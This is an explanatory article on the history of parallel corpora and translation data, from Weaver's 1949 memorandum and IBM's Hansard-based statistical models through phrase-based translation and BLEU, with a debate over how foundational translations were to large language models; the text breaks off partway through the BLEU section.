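# Parallel corpora and translation data in the history of machine translation and large language models

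## What parallel corpora are and what is claimed for them

A parallel corpus is a collection of texts and their translations, usually matched sentence by sentence. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used such collections to build machine translation systems, first with statistical methods and later with neural networks. This work produced the attention mechanism and the Transformer, the network design used in today's large language models. But these models learn mostly from text without translations. Scholars therefore disagree about how much translation data contributed to language AI, and they are not always addressing the same question.

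### Sentence pairs, monolingual text and translation memories

A parallel corpus usually consists of sentence pairs, each made up of a sentence and its translation. Stap's dissertation *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2025) gives the example "How are you today?" and "Wie geht es dir heute?" Word for word, the German reads "How goes it to-you today", so the words do not line up one to one. The German also uses the familiar form "dir", which suits a friend but not a stranger, while the English "you" could address either. The pairing records that the two sentences mean the same, which neither sentence shows alone and which a translator ordinarily supplied.

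Stap notes that researchers often have millions of sentence pairs for English with German or French, but thousands or fewer for many other combinations. Extracting the pairs from whole documents takes some work because translators split, merge, drop and reorder sentences. The European Commission's translation service uses a program that first looks for fixed points such as numbers and paragraph numbering. Where it finds none, it uses the typical ratio of sentence lengths between the two languages, as Steinberger, Eisele and colleagues (2013) explain in *DGT-TM*.

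Monolingual text is text in one language with no translation attached, and there is vastly more of it than parallel text. A collection can include many languages without being parallel. For example, a German newspaper report and an English one about the same election, stored far apart in the same collection, are two pieces of monolingual text, however much their contents overlap.

A translation memory is a tool for translators, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines on its page *EAC Translation Memory* as a collection of small text segments and their translations, kept so that nobody has to translate the same passage twice. The memory on that page comes from electronic application forms and holds segments such as "Country" and "Please specify your home country". The Commission's main release, which Steinberger and colleagues describe, is far larger. It has about 38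 million segments of European Union law in 22 languages, which yield 231 language pairs.

A translation memory does not preserve whole documents. Its segments are not necessarily in their original order, and Steinberger and colleagues point out that the original text cannot be rebuilt from them. A parallel corpus of full texts keeps the order, which matters to a linguist who wants to follow a pronoun from one sentence to the next. Order matters much less to a machine translation system that handles one sentence at a time. Such a system can use a translation memory as a parallel corpus, and the Joint Research Centre lists training statistical translation systems first among the memory's uses.

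### What a language model learns from

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the words so far are "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program generates text by drawing a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the end and running the model again. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein is split into 27.

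A large language model is a neural network that does this with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The network predicts each next token in a very large collection of general text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that follows is the right answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and further training then adapts the resulting base model to particular uses. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why predicting the next token teaches a model so much. A model that can finish the sentence "With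 roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" has learned something about what counts as a flower.

The contrast with machine translation is clearest in the formulas, which Stap gives for both kinds of system. A neural translation system learns the probability of a target sentence y given a source sentence x, one token at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

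A language model learns the probability of a single text x:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A translation system and a language model both predict the next token from the tokens before it. The translation system also conditions every prediction on the source sentence, so each of its training examples has to be a sentence pair, while a language model can be trained on text alone.

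But the text a language model is trained on can include translations. For example, a web page might have a sentence labeled "English" followed by the same sentence in German, labeled "German". Predicting the German tokens well amounts to translating the English sentence, so a model trained only to predict the next token can learn from translations without a separate translation objective. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens and how much it matters.

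### Yamada's claim and the case against it

In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (May 2026), Masaru Yamada of Rikkyo University in Tokyo makes the case for translation data in its most general form, calling it "a foundational, not a peripheral, resource for language AI". Most of the paper concerns copyright, contracts and pay. Yamada argues that translators' work passed through agencies and the open web into AI systems without credit or pay, and ends with proposals for sharing the proceeds. The historical claim supports this argument because translators have a stronger case for a share if language AI owes more to translations.

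Yamada gives several reasons. One is that a translation memory already has the form needed for supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the desired answer. The source segment is the input, and its translation is the desired output. Another is that statistical and neural translation systems learned from such pairs. Yamada also stresses that the Transformer's inventors developed and tested it on translation, which he calls the "central laboratory" of the field. Lastly, developers still use parallel corpora to strengthen multilingual models.

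For the whole claim he cites Lin, Martins and Schütze (2024), but their study, *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation for Multilingual Large Language Models*, bears on only a small part of it. They further trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model that was already pretrained, on sentence pairs between English and five other languages. With 10,000 well-filtered pairs, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter version on tests of translation, question answering and text classification rose from 52.8 to 54.0. With 50,000 pairs it reached 53.9. The experiment measured the modest gain from training a finished model on translations, and was not designed to test whether anyone could have built the model without them.

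Yamada acknowledges that it would be wrong to say that large language models were born of translation data alone. He grants that their core since OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018 has been pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled, monolingual text, and that parallel corpora are "not its principal material". He claims instead that translation data were one of the foundational resources across five areas: the history of machine translation, multilingual representation learning, the Transformer, the use of parallel corpora, and instruction tuning for translation (further training on translation requests with their answers). Three of these areas are about translation, so one would expect translation data to matter there. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other two, the Transformer and multilingual representation learning. The claim is easy to accept if "language AI" includes machine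 translation, but much harder to establish if the term means large language models.

The opposing case starts from the content of pretraining data. Balashov (2025), a philosopher at the University of Georgia, writes in *Translation in the Wild* that large language models "are not trained on any translation-related objective". He puts the multilingual share of their pretraining text at about 3 to 10 per cent in most cases, and translated sentences are a very small part of that. Even when a document contains both versions of a sentence, other text usually separates them, so next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn from the pair. Stap writes that in the era of large language models "monolingual data serves a foundational role", using the adjective Yamada applied to parallel data.

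For the experiments in *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) gathered 88 million sentence pairs between English and either Chinese or Indonesian. After processing, these came to about 4.5 billion tokens, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the amount of text used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Translations exist for many other language pairs, and newer models cover many more languages; Jurafsky and Martin give 119 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 140 for Google's Gemini. However, a model that covers more languages has not necessarily been trained on more translations.

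Qorib and colleagues report that some people believe parallel data are no longer necessary for multilingual models, because large language models can translate well without deliberate training on them. They reject that conclusion based on their own experiments. Parallel data are also sometimes included on purpose. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, describe adding a small portion of sentence pairs to the pretraining text as a common technique. The presence of translations in the training text, or their small share of it, is therefore not enough to show whether they matter.

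### Four meanings of "foundational"

Although Balashov disagrees with Yamada, he also writes that all the landmark achievements leading up to generative AI came out of machine translation, and he calls it unfair that people so rarely mention this. The two positions are compatible because "foundational" can mean at least four things: that translations were the training material, that researchers invented the methods while working on translation, that they used translations to measure progress, or that a particular ability depends on translations. Whether translations were foundational may depend on which meaning is used.

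As a claim about training material, the word fits statistical and neural translation systems almost by definition, since they learn from sentence pairs. For a large language model, the claim needs evidence. Researchers can count the translations in the pretraining text, or they can remove them, retrain the model and measure how much its performance drops, which is called an ablation. The two methods can give different results, because translations may carry information missing from the rest of the text even if they are a tiny fraction of it, and may be redundant even if they are plentiful.

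The claim about invention concerns where ideas came from, so it does not depend on what current models are trained on. Balashov's list includes sequence-to-sequence networks (which turn one string of tokens into another), attention, the Transformer and the method of cutting words into smaller pieces. He says researchers introduced all of them to improve machine translation by two or three points on the standard scale. A sceptic can reply that someone working on another problem would have found the same methods a little later. Yamada concludes from the Transformer's origin that translators' labour underlies the history of generative AI. This moves from the problem of translation to the work of translators, so it also requires the premise that the inventors depended on parallel corpora to build their designs and to find out that they worked.

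Researchers have also used human translations to evaluate machine translation. BLEU scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how far a machine's output overlaps with one or more human reference translations. Stap writes that BLEU has been the standard measure for more than two decades and that until recently virtually every paper on machine translation reported it. FLORES-101, a widely used test collection, consists of 3,001 sentences that professionals translated into 101 languages, far fewer than the millions of pairs in a training corpus. The number of tokens is therefore no guide to the importance of translations in this role. Establishing their importance would require evidence that scores on translation tests influenced which designs researchers kept, and that these choices then affected language AI outside translation.

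The remaining meaning, whether a model would have a given ability if its training text contained no translations, is narrower and easier to test. The answer can depend on the ability. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 ablation study, removing all bilingual text cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, and restoring only the parallel documents brought it back to 20.2. Leino and Tiedemann studied shared representations, which are internal states that are similar for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. They trained four models on English and Finnish, with sentence pairs making up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the text, and all four ended with about the same degree of sharing. Each model has 1.4 billion parameters, which leaves open whether the result holds for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B,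 which has almost 300 times as many.

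## 1949 to 1993: the Canadian Hansard and the first statistical models

The idea of statistical translation is older than any machine-readable parallel corpus. In 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, circulated a memorandum on using the new electronic computers for translation. He suggested treating a foreign text as English in code and applying the methods of wartime codebreaking and of information theory, which Claude Shannon and others were then developing. Researchers soon dropped the idea. For most of the next four decades they built systems from handwritten dictionaries, grammars to analyse the source sentence, and rules to turn that analysis into a sentence in the target language.

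In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a small system of this kind, which translated selected Russian sentences using 250 words and six rules. Larger systems had trouble with ambiguity. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in the field, argued in 1960 that a program would often need encyclopaedic knowledge to choose between the senses of a word. Translating "The box was in the pen", for example, requires knowing that a box fits into a child's playpen but not into a writing pen. In the ALPAC report of 1966, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that machine translation was not worth its cost compared with human translation, and American funding fell sharply.

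These systems did not learn from existing translations. In 1984, Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University proposed that a program should store example sentences with their translations and translate a new sentence by analogy with the closest example. For instance, a program might store "A man eats vegetables", where the Japanese verb is *taberu*, and "Acid eats metal", where the verb is *okasu*. Given "He eats potatoes", it would use a thesaurus to determine that potatoes are closer to vegetables than to metal, and pick *taberu*. Nagao's method relied mainly on stored translations but did not use them to estimate probabilities. A group at IBM that had been working on dictation took that step.

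### Language models for speech recognition

Fred Jelinek, an information theorist from Cornell University, joined IBM's new speech recognition group in 1972 and soon took charge of it. As Jelinek recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), the group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, the basic problem of information theory. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, but the computer receives only an acoustic signal A. The recogniser looks for the words that make P(A | W) × P(W) as large as possible. P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce A. P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W, and it is higher for "recognise speech" than for "wreck a nice beach", which sounds almost the same.

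The group called P(W) the language model. According to Jelinek, this term originated at IBM, as did "perplexity", a measure of how hard the next word is to predict. To estimate P(W), the group followed a suggestion by the IBM computer scientist John Cocke and predicted each word from the two words before it. For the basic estimate, they divided the number of times the three words occurred in sequence in a training text by the number of times the first two did. Many valid sequences never occurred in the training text, and an estimate of zero would have made the recogniser fail on them. The group therefore mixed the frequencies of three-word sequences, called trigrams, with those of word pairs and single words.

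A trigram model is far cruder than a large language model, but it also predicts the next word and needs only monolingual text. Shannon had already experimented with such word statistics in the 1940s, so the language model itself is an exception to Balashov's remark that the landmark achievements leading up to generative AI all came out of machine translation.

### How IBM obtained the Hansard

To apply the same approach to translation, the group needed a very large number of translated sentences in computer-readable form. The Canadian Parliament had them, because the law required its proceedings, called the Hansard, to appear in both English and French. Translators worked through the night to complete the two versions. Christine Mitchell writes in The Walrus that Cocke heard about the computer-readable record by chance from the passenger next to him on a plane, apparently a Canadian government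 employee. In the mid-1980s, a magnetic tape holding fourteen years of debates arrived at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. No official record shows that IBM requested the data or that Canada decided to release it. The researchers used only the English half, for a spell-checker, until Cocke pressed them to look at both languages together.

The Canadian government had funded its own attempt to translate the Hansard by computer since 1965. Kathleen Booth, a mathematician who led the team at the University of Saskatchewan with her husband Andrew, worked with the frequencies of word orders and aimed for rough output that people could correct. The government cut the team's funding soon after 1972 and backed a group in Montreal that wrote grammars and dictionaries. That project ended in 1981 with a working system for weather bulletins but none for the Hansard. Mitchell blames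 politics, including the federal Translation Bureau's concern for polished French. But Booth lost her funding around the time IBM's Hansard record begins, so she could hardly have built a system like IBM's even with more support.

Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) reported in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* that they had obtained about 100 million words of English text and the corresponding French. The text was a collection of documents, but the planned models needed sentence pairs.

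### Matching sentences by length

In 1991, two groups published nearly the same method for matching sentences with their translations. Longer sentences tend to have longer translations, so a program can match sentences by length without using the meaning of the words. Brown, Lai and Mercer at IBM measured length in words (*Aligning Sentences in Parallel Corpora*, 1991), while Gale and Church at AT&T Bell Laboratories measured it in characters (*A Program for Aligning Sentences in Bilingual Corpora*, 1991).

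Gale and Church score a proposed match by the quantity

δ = (l₂ − l₁) / √(6.8 × l₁)

where l₁ and l₂ are the two lengths in characters. They estimated the constant 6.8 from the economic reports of a Swiss bank. For an English sentence of 100 characters, a French candidate of 110 characters gives δ ≈ 0.4, and one of 160 characters gives δ ≈ 2.3. Under their model, true translations differ by at least 10 characters about 70 per cent of the time and by at least 60 characters only about 2 per cent of the time, so the shorter candidate scores much better.

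The score for each match also depends on how common its pattern is. In the bank reports, 89 per cent of matches paired one sentence with one other, and about 9 per cent paired two sentences with one. In the remaining cases, a sentence had no counterpart or two sentences matched two. The program then finds the best-scoring sequence of matches for the whole paragraph by dynamic programming, a standard technique that avoids trying every sequence.

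On the bank reports, which existed in English, French and German, the program got 55 of 1,316 matches wrong, or 4.2 per cent. It missed all 13 cases in which a sentence had no counterpart. The program also scored each match, and keeping only the best-scoring 80 per cent reduced the error rate to 0.7 per cent. Gale and Church estimated from less formal tests that the error rate on the Hansard was about 2 per cent, and they thought the Hansard's translations were more literal than those of the bank reports.

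Brown, Lai and Mercer worked with the Hansards of 1973 to 1986, which contained about 3.5 million English and 3.7 million French sentences. They used speakers' names, time stamps and similar notes as fixed points, and discarded the roughly 10 per cent of the text where the English and French notes did not agree. Their program ran for ten days on a mainframe computer and produced 2,869,041 pairs of one English and one French sentence. In a random sample of 1,000 pairs, the researchers found six that were not translations of each other. The method made it practical to extract millions of sentence pairs from a record not written for that purpose, and researchers later applied the same approach to the records of other parliaments.

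### The noisy-channel rule for translation

IBM's rule for translation has the same form as its rule for dictation. Given a French sentence f, the system should choose the English sentence e for which P(e | f), the probability of the English given the French, is greatest. Bayes' theorem rewrites this probability as

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

The French sentence is the same whichever translation the system considers, so P(f) has no effect on the choice. The system can therefore choose

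ê = the e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the language model, as in dictation, and P(f | e) is the translation model, which takes the place of the acoustic model. To translate French into English, the group worked in the opposite direction, estimating how English sentences turn into French ones. They treated a French sentence as if the speaker had an English sentence in mind and it came out garbled as French.

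Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993) explain in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* why they did not estimate P(e | f) directly. Their translation models gave most of their probability to garbled strings of words, so a direct model of P(e | f) would have produced garbled English. In P(f | e) this fault does little harm, because the garbled strings are French ones that nobody will ask the system to translate. For "la maison blanche", a translation model that ignores word order gives the same score to "the white house" and "the house white". The language model then gives a higher score to "the white house" because it is good English.

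The two factors also need different data. A researcher can estimate P(e) from any English text, but P(f | e) only from sentence pairs. In the main experiment of 1990, Brown and colleagues estimated the translation model from 117,000 sentence pairs and the language model from 570,000 English sentences. The English sentences also came from the Hansard, but the language model did not use their French translations. IBM later added 100 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and the news agency UPI. Even the first statistical translation systems therefore relied partly on monolingual text, and the group could train the language model on more data without more translations.

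Brown and colleagues also tested the language model on its own. They took 38 English sentences of up to ten words, jumbled the words of each and had a trigram model from a speech recognition system choose the most probable order. The model restored 24 sentences exactly and reordered another eight without changing their meaning. The researchers acknowledged that longer sentences would have produced worse results because the number of possible orders grows so fast with length.

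### IBM Model 1 by hand

To estimate P(f | e), the group needed word alignments, which record which French words correspond to which English words, but the Hansard does not contain them. (Attention, introduced for neural translation in 2014, computes something similar.) The group could have found the translation probabilities by counting aligned words, or worked out the likely alignments from the probabilities, but it had neither. It therefore used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts with a guess and improves it step by step. This method also came from speech recognition, where researchers had recordings and transcripts but no record of which stretch of sound belonged to which word.

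Brown and colleagues described five models in 1993, and Model 1 is simple enough to work by hand. It assumes that each French word comes from one of the English words in the paired sentence, and that every English position is equally likely to be the source before the words themselves are considered. Its main parameters are the translation probabilities t(f | e), where t(f | e) is the probability that the English word e produces the French word f. The example below leaves out the empty English word that the full model uses to account for French words without a counterpart.

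Suppose the whole parallel corpus consists of two sentence pairs: "la maison / the house" and "la fleur / the flower". There are three French words, so at the start each English word has probability 1/3 of producing any of them. In each pass, the algorithm divides one unit of credit for every French word among the English words of its pair, in proportion to the current translation probabilities:

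credit to e for f = t(f | e) / (sum of t(f | e′) over all English words e′ in the sentence)

In the first pass all the probabilities are equal, so each French word counts as 1/2 for each of the two English words in its pair. The counts for "the" are 1 for "la", which appears in both pairs, 1/2 for "maison" and 1/2 for "fleur", a total of 2. Dividing by the total gives t(la | the) = 1/2, while t(maison | the) and t(fleur | the) fall to 1/4. The counts for "house" are 1/2 for "la" and 1/2 for "maison", so t(maison | house) = 1/2.

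The next pass uses these new values. "La" still splits its credit evenly in each pair, because "the" is as likely to produce it as "house" or "flower" is. But "maison" now has probability 1/4 under "the" and 1/2 under "house", so "the" receives 1/3 of the credit and "house" 2/3. "Fleur" likewise splits between "the" and "flower". The total for "the" is 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, and t(la | the) = 1 ÷ 5/3 = 0.6. The total for "house" is 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, and t(maison | house) = 2/3 ÷ 7/6 = 4/7.

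| French word and English source | Start | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "la" from "the" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "maison" from "the" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "la" from "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| "maison" from "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With more passes, t(la | the) and t(maison | house) both approach 1. The algorithm needs no dictionary because "la" and "the" occur together in both pairs. As "the" accounts for more of "la", more of "house" is left to account for "maison".

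Real sentences can have a huge number of possible alignments. One example in the 1993 paper pairs an English question of 15 words and punctuation marks with a French translation of 21. Each French item can come from any of the 15 English items or from the empty word, so there are 16²¹ possible alignments, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Model 1 treats each French item independently, so instead of listing every alignment, the algorithm adds up 16 probabilities for each of the 21 French items and multiplies the 21 sums. Brown and colleagues note that they did not know of this shortcut in 1990 and were therefore limited to vocabularies of 9,000 words.

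### From Model 1 to Candide

Model 1 ignores word order. In Model 2, the probability that two words correspond also depends on their positions. Model 3 adds what the group called fertility, the number of French words that an English word produces. "Not", for example, usually produces two, "ne" and "pas". Model 4 lets groups of words move together and can learn that French adjectives tend to follow their nouns. Model 5 corrects a flaw that let Models 3 and 4 put two words in the same place. The simpler models supply starting values for the more complex ones. The additions to Model 1 had no equivalent in dictation, where sounds arrive in the same order as the words. They were the group's main contribution specific to translation, and only a parallel corpus could supply the numbers for them.

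For the 1993 paper, Brown and colleagues trained the models on 1,778,620 sentence pairs of up to 30 words per side. The vocabularies of 42,005 English and 58,016 French words allowed over 2.4 billion possible word pairs, all equally probable at the start. After twelve passes, about 1.7 million pairs still had probabilities above a small threshold, an average of 39 French words for each English word. The program linked "starred" to "marquées d'un astérisque" without any prior knowledge of either language. The paper gives many such alignments but no scores for translation. Brown and colleagues described their models as effective for aligning words but still in need of improvement for translating.

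The probabilities also reflect usage in the Hansard rather than in English and French generally. In an earlier run on 40,000 sentence pairs, Brown and colleagues found that the most probable translation of "hear" was "bravo", at 0.992, while "entendre", the ordinary French verb, had a probability of 0.005. English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

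Brown and colleagues reported a small pilot test of translation itself in 1990. They restricted the system to the 1,000 most frequent English words and 1,700 French ones, and had it translate 73 new sentences from the Hansard. Four of the results matched the official translation exactly, and 18 had the same meaning in different words. Another 13 were legitimate translations with a somewhat different meaning, such as "I have received this request in effect" where the Hansard has "Such a request was made". The researchers counted all 35 as reasonable, a success rate of 48 per cent. Of the rest, 11 were wrong and 27 were ungrammatical.

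One of the researchers then corrected the output, which took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch. The researchers concluded that the system saved about 60 per cent of the work, measured in keystrokes. This measure favours the system because it leaves out the work of reading the French and finding the mistakes. The tiny vocabulary also made the task much easier than translating the Hansard as a whole.

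Later tests used a full system, Candide. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that it was trained on 2,205,733 sentence pairs, mostly from the Hansard. Training took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations. A trigram model supplied most of P(e). To find a good English sentence without trying them all, the group adapted a search method from speech recognition that extends the most promising partial translations word by word. Only 5 per cent of Candide's errors came from this search. The rest occurred because the models had given a higher probability to a worse translation.

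The US defence research agency ARPA (also known as DARPA) funded Candide and two other research systems and compared them in regular evaluations. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes the 1992 evaluation, in which readers took a comprehension test on the translations and panels judged how faithful the translations were to the source. For 1993 the evaluators replaced this with scores from 0 to 1 for fluency and for adequacy, which measures how much of a professional translation's content the output conveys. They rescored the 1992 output the same way for comparison.

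| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide alone | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Translator using Candide | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 |

Translators working without Candide scored about 0.84 for fluency. Candide alone improved clearly within a year but remained well below human quality. It was more useful as an aid to translators, who needed 69 per cent of their usual time when using it in 1992 and 62.5 per cent in 1993. Their translations were about as fluent as those made without it.

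### The objections and IBM's replies

Much of the field had been hostile to the idea. Mitchell reports in The Walrus that the Canadian researcher Pierre Isabelle remembered listeners at an early presentation shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief. On 1 March 1988, an anonymous reviewer had rejected the group's first paper as beyond the scope of COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics. The reviewer wrote that Weaver's statistical approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek quoted the review in his 2009 speech, and the blog post *crude force of computers is not science* (2010) reproduces it. The group still presented its work at COLING that year.

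Brown and colleagues argued instead that the early work failed because Weaver's successors lacked fast computers and machine-readable text. By 1990, computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. This answers the reviewer's historical argument well, since nobody had been able to give the method a fair trial. But their explanation did not show that the method would work, and the IBM group had granted that it could refute its critics only with a machine that produced satisfactory translations.

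Many linguists objected more fundamentally that translators first understand a sentence and then express its meaning in the other language, whereas IBM's system had no representation of meaning. Brown and colleagues conceded that their equation was "fanciful at best" as a picture of a human translator. But they argued that good enough values for P(e) and P(f | e) would give translations of any desired quality, regardless of how people translate. Whether one could get close enough to those values was a question for experiment. The argument is sound in principle, but the trigram model was an obvious weak point because it cannot connect words more than two places apart. Candide's developers were already working on a language model with a grammar to capture longer connections.

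A 1992 conference in Montreal was devoted to the dispute. The British AI researcher Yorick Wilks compared IBM's method to the folk tale in which a traveller claims to make soup from a stone and then borrows the real ingredients one by one. Wilks predicted, as Mitchell recounts in *Whether Something Works*, that IBM would have to add linguistic knowledge to improve its results. IBM had already added some. The version that Berger and colleagues describe converts both languages into an intermediate form before translating, partly so that the system does not have to learn "parle / speaks" and "parlent / speak" as unrelated facts. IBM's researchers kept any such change that improved performance. Brown and colleagues hoped to bring linguistics into a probabilistic framework rather than do away with it.

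The conference closed with a mock medieval disputation in which the speakers defended the approach they did not practise. Geoffrey Sampson, arguing for the rule-based side, asked why a computer should have to discover from the Hansard that "starred" goes with "marquées d'un astérisque" when people could tell it. That is a reasonable question about a single phrase, but less so about the 1.7 million word pairs that remained after training, which nobody would want to enter by hand. Martin Kay, a veteran of the field, objected in his summing-up that a corpus of translations covers only part of the job, because it does not record how readers interpret a text or when a particular wording is appropriate. IBM's models did not address this, since they translated each sentence in isolation.

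Mitchell also argues that the ARPA evaluations helped the statistical approach win because they compared machines with other machines rather than with professional translators. The programme's head did want to measure the algorithms without human involvement. But the evaluations also included professional translations and timed translators working with and without Candide, so they showed how far the system fell short.

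IBM's researchers were cautious about the system's prospects. When a critic at the 1992 conference asked Robert Mercer how he would deal with its remaining errors, he replied, "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not", according to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992). The magazine reported no clear sign that IBM would soon develop a product. By 1994 Mercer and Peter Brown had left for Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm. But they had published their equations, and Gale and Church had donated 90 million words of sentence-aligned Hansard text to a data collection run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, so other groups could now train such models without their own Hansard tape.

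## 1993 to 2013: phrase-based translation, BLEU and very large language models

IBM had not published its software. In 1999, researchers at a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University wrote a free program for training IBM's models. Franz Och, a German computer scientist, extended it into GIZA++, which became the usual tool for word alignment. By then researchers were moving away from translating word by word, and they used the alignments to collect translations of whole phrases.

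### Translating phrase by phrase

In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003), Koehn, Och and Marcu define a phrase as any run of consecutive words, whether or not it is a grammatical unit. They give the German "es gibt", which means "there is" but is literally "it gives", as an example of an expression that a system should store whole. They compared several ways of building a table of phrases with their translations, and the most successful started from word alignments.

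An IBM model links each foreign word to at most one English word. Koehn and colleagues therefore ran GIZA++ in both directions, kept the links both runs found, and added some that only one run found, mostly next to links already kept. Their program then extracted every pair of phrases whose words were linked only to each other.

Suppose the corpus contains "Heute gibt es Fisch" and its translation "Today there is fish", with links from "heute" to "today", "gibt" to "is", "es" to "there" and "Fisch" to "fish". The program extracts eight phrase pairs. Four pair single words, and the others are "gibt es / there is", "heute gibt es / today there is", "gibt es Fisch / there is fish" and the whole sentence. It does not extract a translation for "heute gibt", because the English words from "today" to "is" include "there", which is linked to "es".

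Scoring the pairs only takes counting. For a German phrase f and an English phrase e,

φ(f | e) = (number of times f and e were extracted together) / (number of times e was extracted)

If the program extracted "there is" 200 times, 50 of them with "gibt es", then φ(gibt es | there is) = 0.25. From 320,000 sentence pairs, the program extracted about 3.2 million different phrase pairs of up to four words. Most phrases are rare, and such estimates are unreliable for rare phrases, so Koehn and colleagues added a second score, the lexical weight. It measures how well the individual words in the two phrases translate each other.

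To translate a sentence, the system divides it into phrases, looks up translations for each and tries them in different orders. It then has to choose among the results. In the standard version, which Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012), in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data*, describe, it picks the English sentence e with the highest weighted sum

λ₁ × h₁(e, f) + λ₂ × h₂(e, f) + λ₃ × h₃(e, f) + …

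Each h is a score and each λ its weight. The main scores are the logarithm of the phrase probabilities, the logarithm of the language model's probability, a penalty for moving phrases far from their original order, and the number of words. With only the phrase and language model scores, each weighted 1, the sum is the logarithm of P(f | e) × P(e), so IBM's noisy-channel rule is a special case.

For "Heute gibt es Fisch", the system might compare "Today there is fish" with the word-for-word "Today gives it fish". Suppose φ(gibt | gives) is 0.6 and φ(es | it) is 0.5. Their product, 0.3, is slightly better than the 0.25 for "gibt es" as a phrase, and the logarithms are −1.2 and −1.4. But "gives it fish" is odd English, so the language model might score that sentence −19 and the other one −12. With weights of 1, the totals are −20.2 and −13.4, and the system chooses "Today there is fish". (The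 two sentences have the same length, word order and translations of "heute" and "Fisch", so the remaining scores do not affect the choice.)

Phrase-based translation got higher BLEU scores than IBM's Model 4 in six language pairs. From French to English, the score rose from 27.9 to 32.9 with phrases, and to 33.9 when the lexical weight was added. From Chinese to English, it rose from 11.9 to 14.0 with phrases, and to 14.2 with the lexical weight. The Model 4 system also used a different search method, so phrases may not explain the whole difference. Most of the training and test sentences came from Europarl, a parallel corpus of European Parliament debates.

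Phrases of up to three words gave nearly all of the improvement. Koehn and colleagues also tried keeping only phrases that formed grammatical units, as some linguistically minded researchers had proposed. This removed more than 80 per cent of the phrase pairs, including "es gibt / there is", and lowered the scores.

In 2007 Koehn and others released Moses, an open-source toolkit that builds a complete phrase-based system from a parallel corpus. Turchi and colleagues explain that it runs GIZA++, extracts the phrases, trains the language model with a standard tool and sets the weights. With Moses, a university group could build a competitive system without writing most of the software.

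### How BLEU turned translations into a measure

Setting the weights and comparing designs both required a quick way to measure quality. Human evaluation took weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed scoring output automatically by its overlap with reference translations. They worked at IBM, and the name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". The formula is

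BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the proportion of words in the output that also occur in a reference translation, p₂ is the same proportion for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that uses it most. Without this limit, an output consisting of "the" seven times would get a p₁ of 1 instead of 2/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat".

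BP penalizes output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. BLEU's original scale runs from 0 to 1, but researchers usually multiply scores by 100.

Suppose the reference is "there is fresh fish on the menu today" and the system produces "there is fish on the menu today". All seven words occur in the reference, so p₁ = 7/7. Five of the six two-word sequences match, all except "is fish", so p₂ = 5/6. Three of the five three-word sequences and two of the four four-word sequences match, so p₃ = 3/5 and p₄ = 2/4. The product is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.707. The output has seven words and the reference eight, so BP = e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.867. The score is 0.867 × 0.707 = 0.613, or 61.3.

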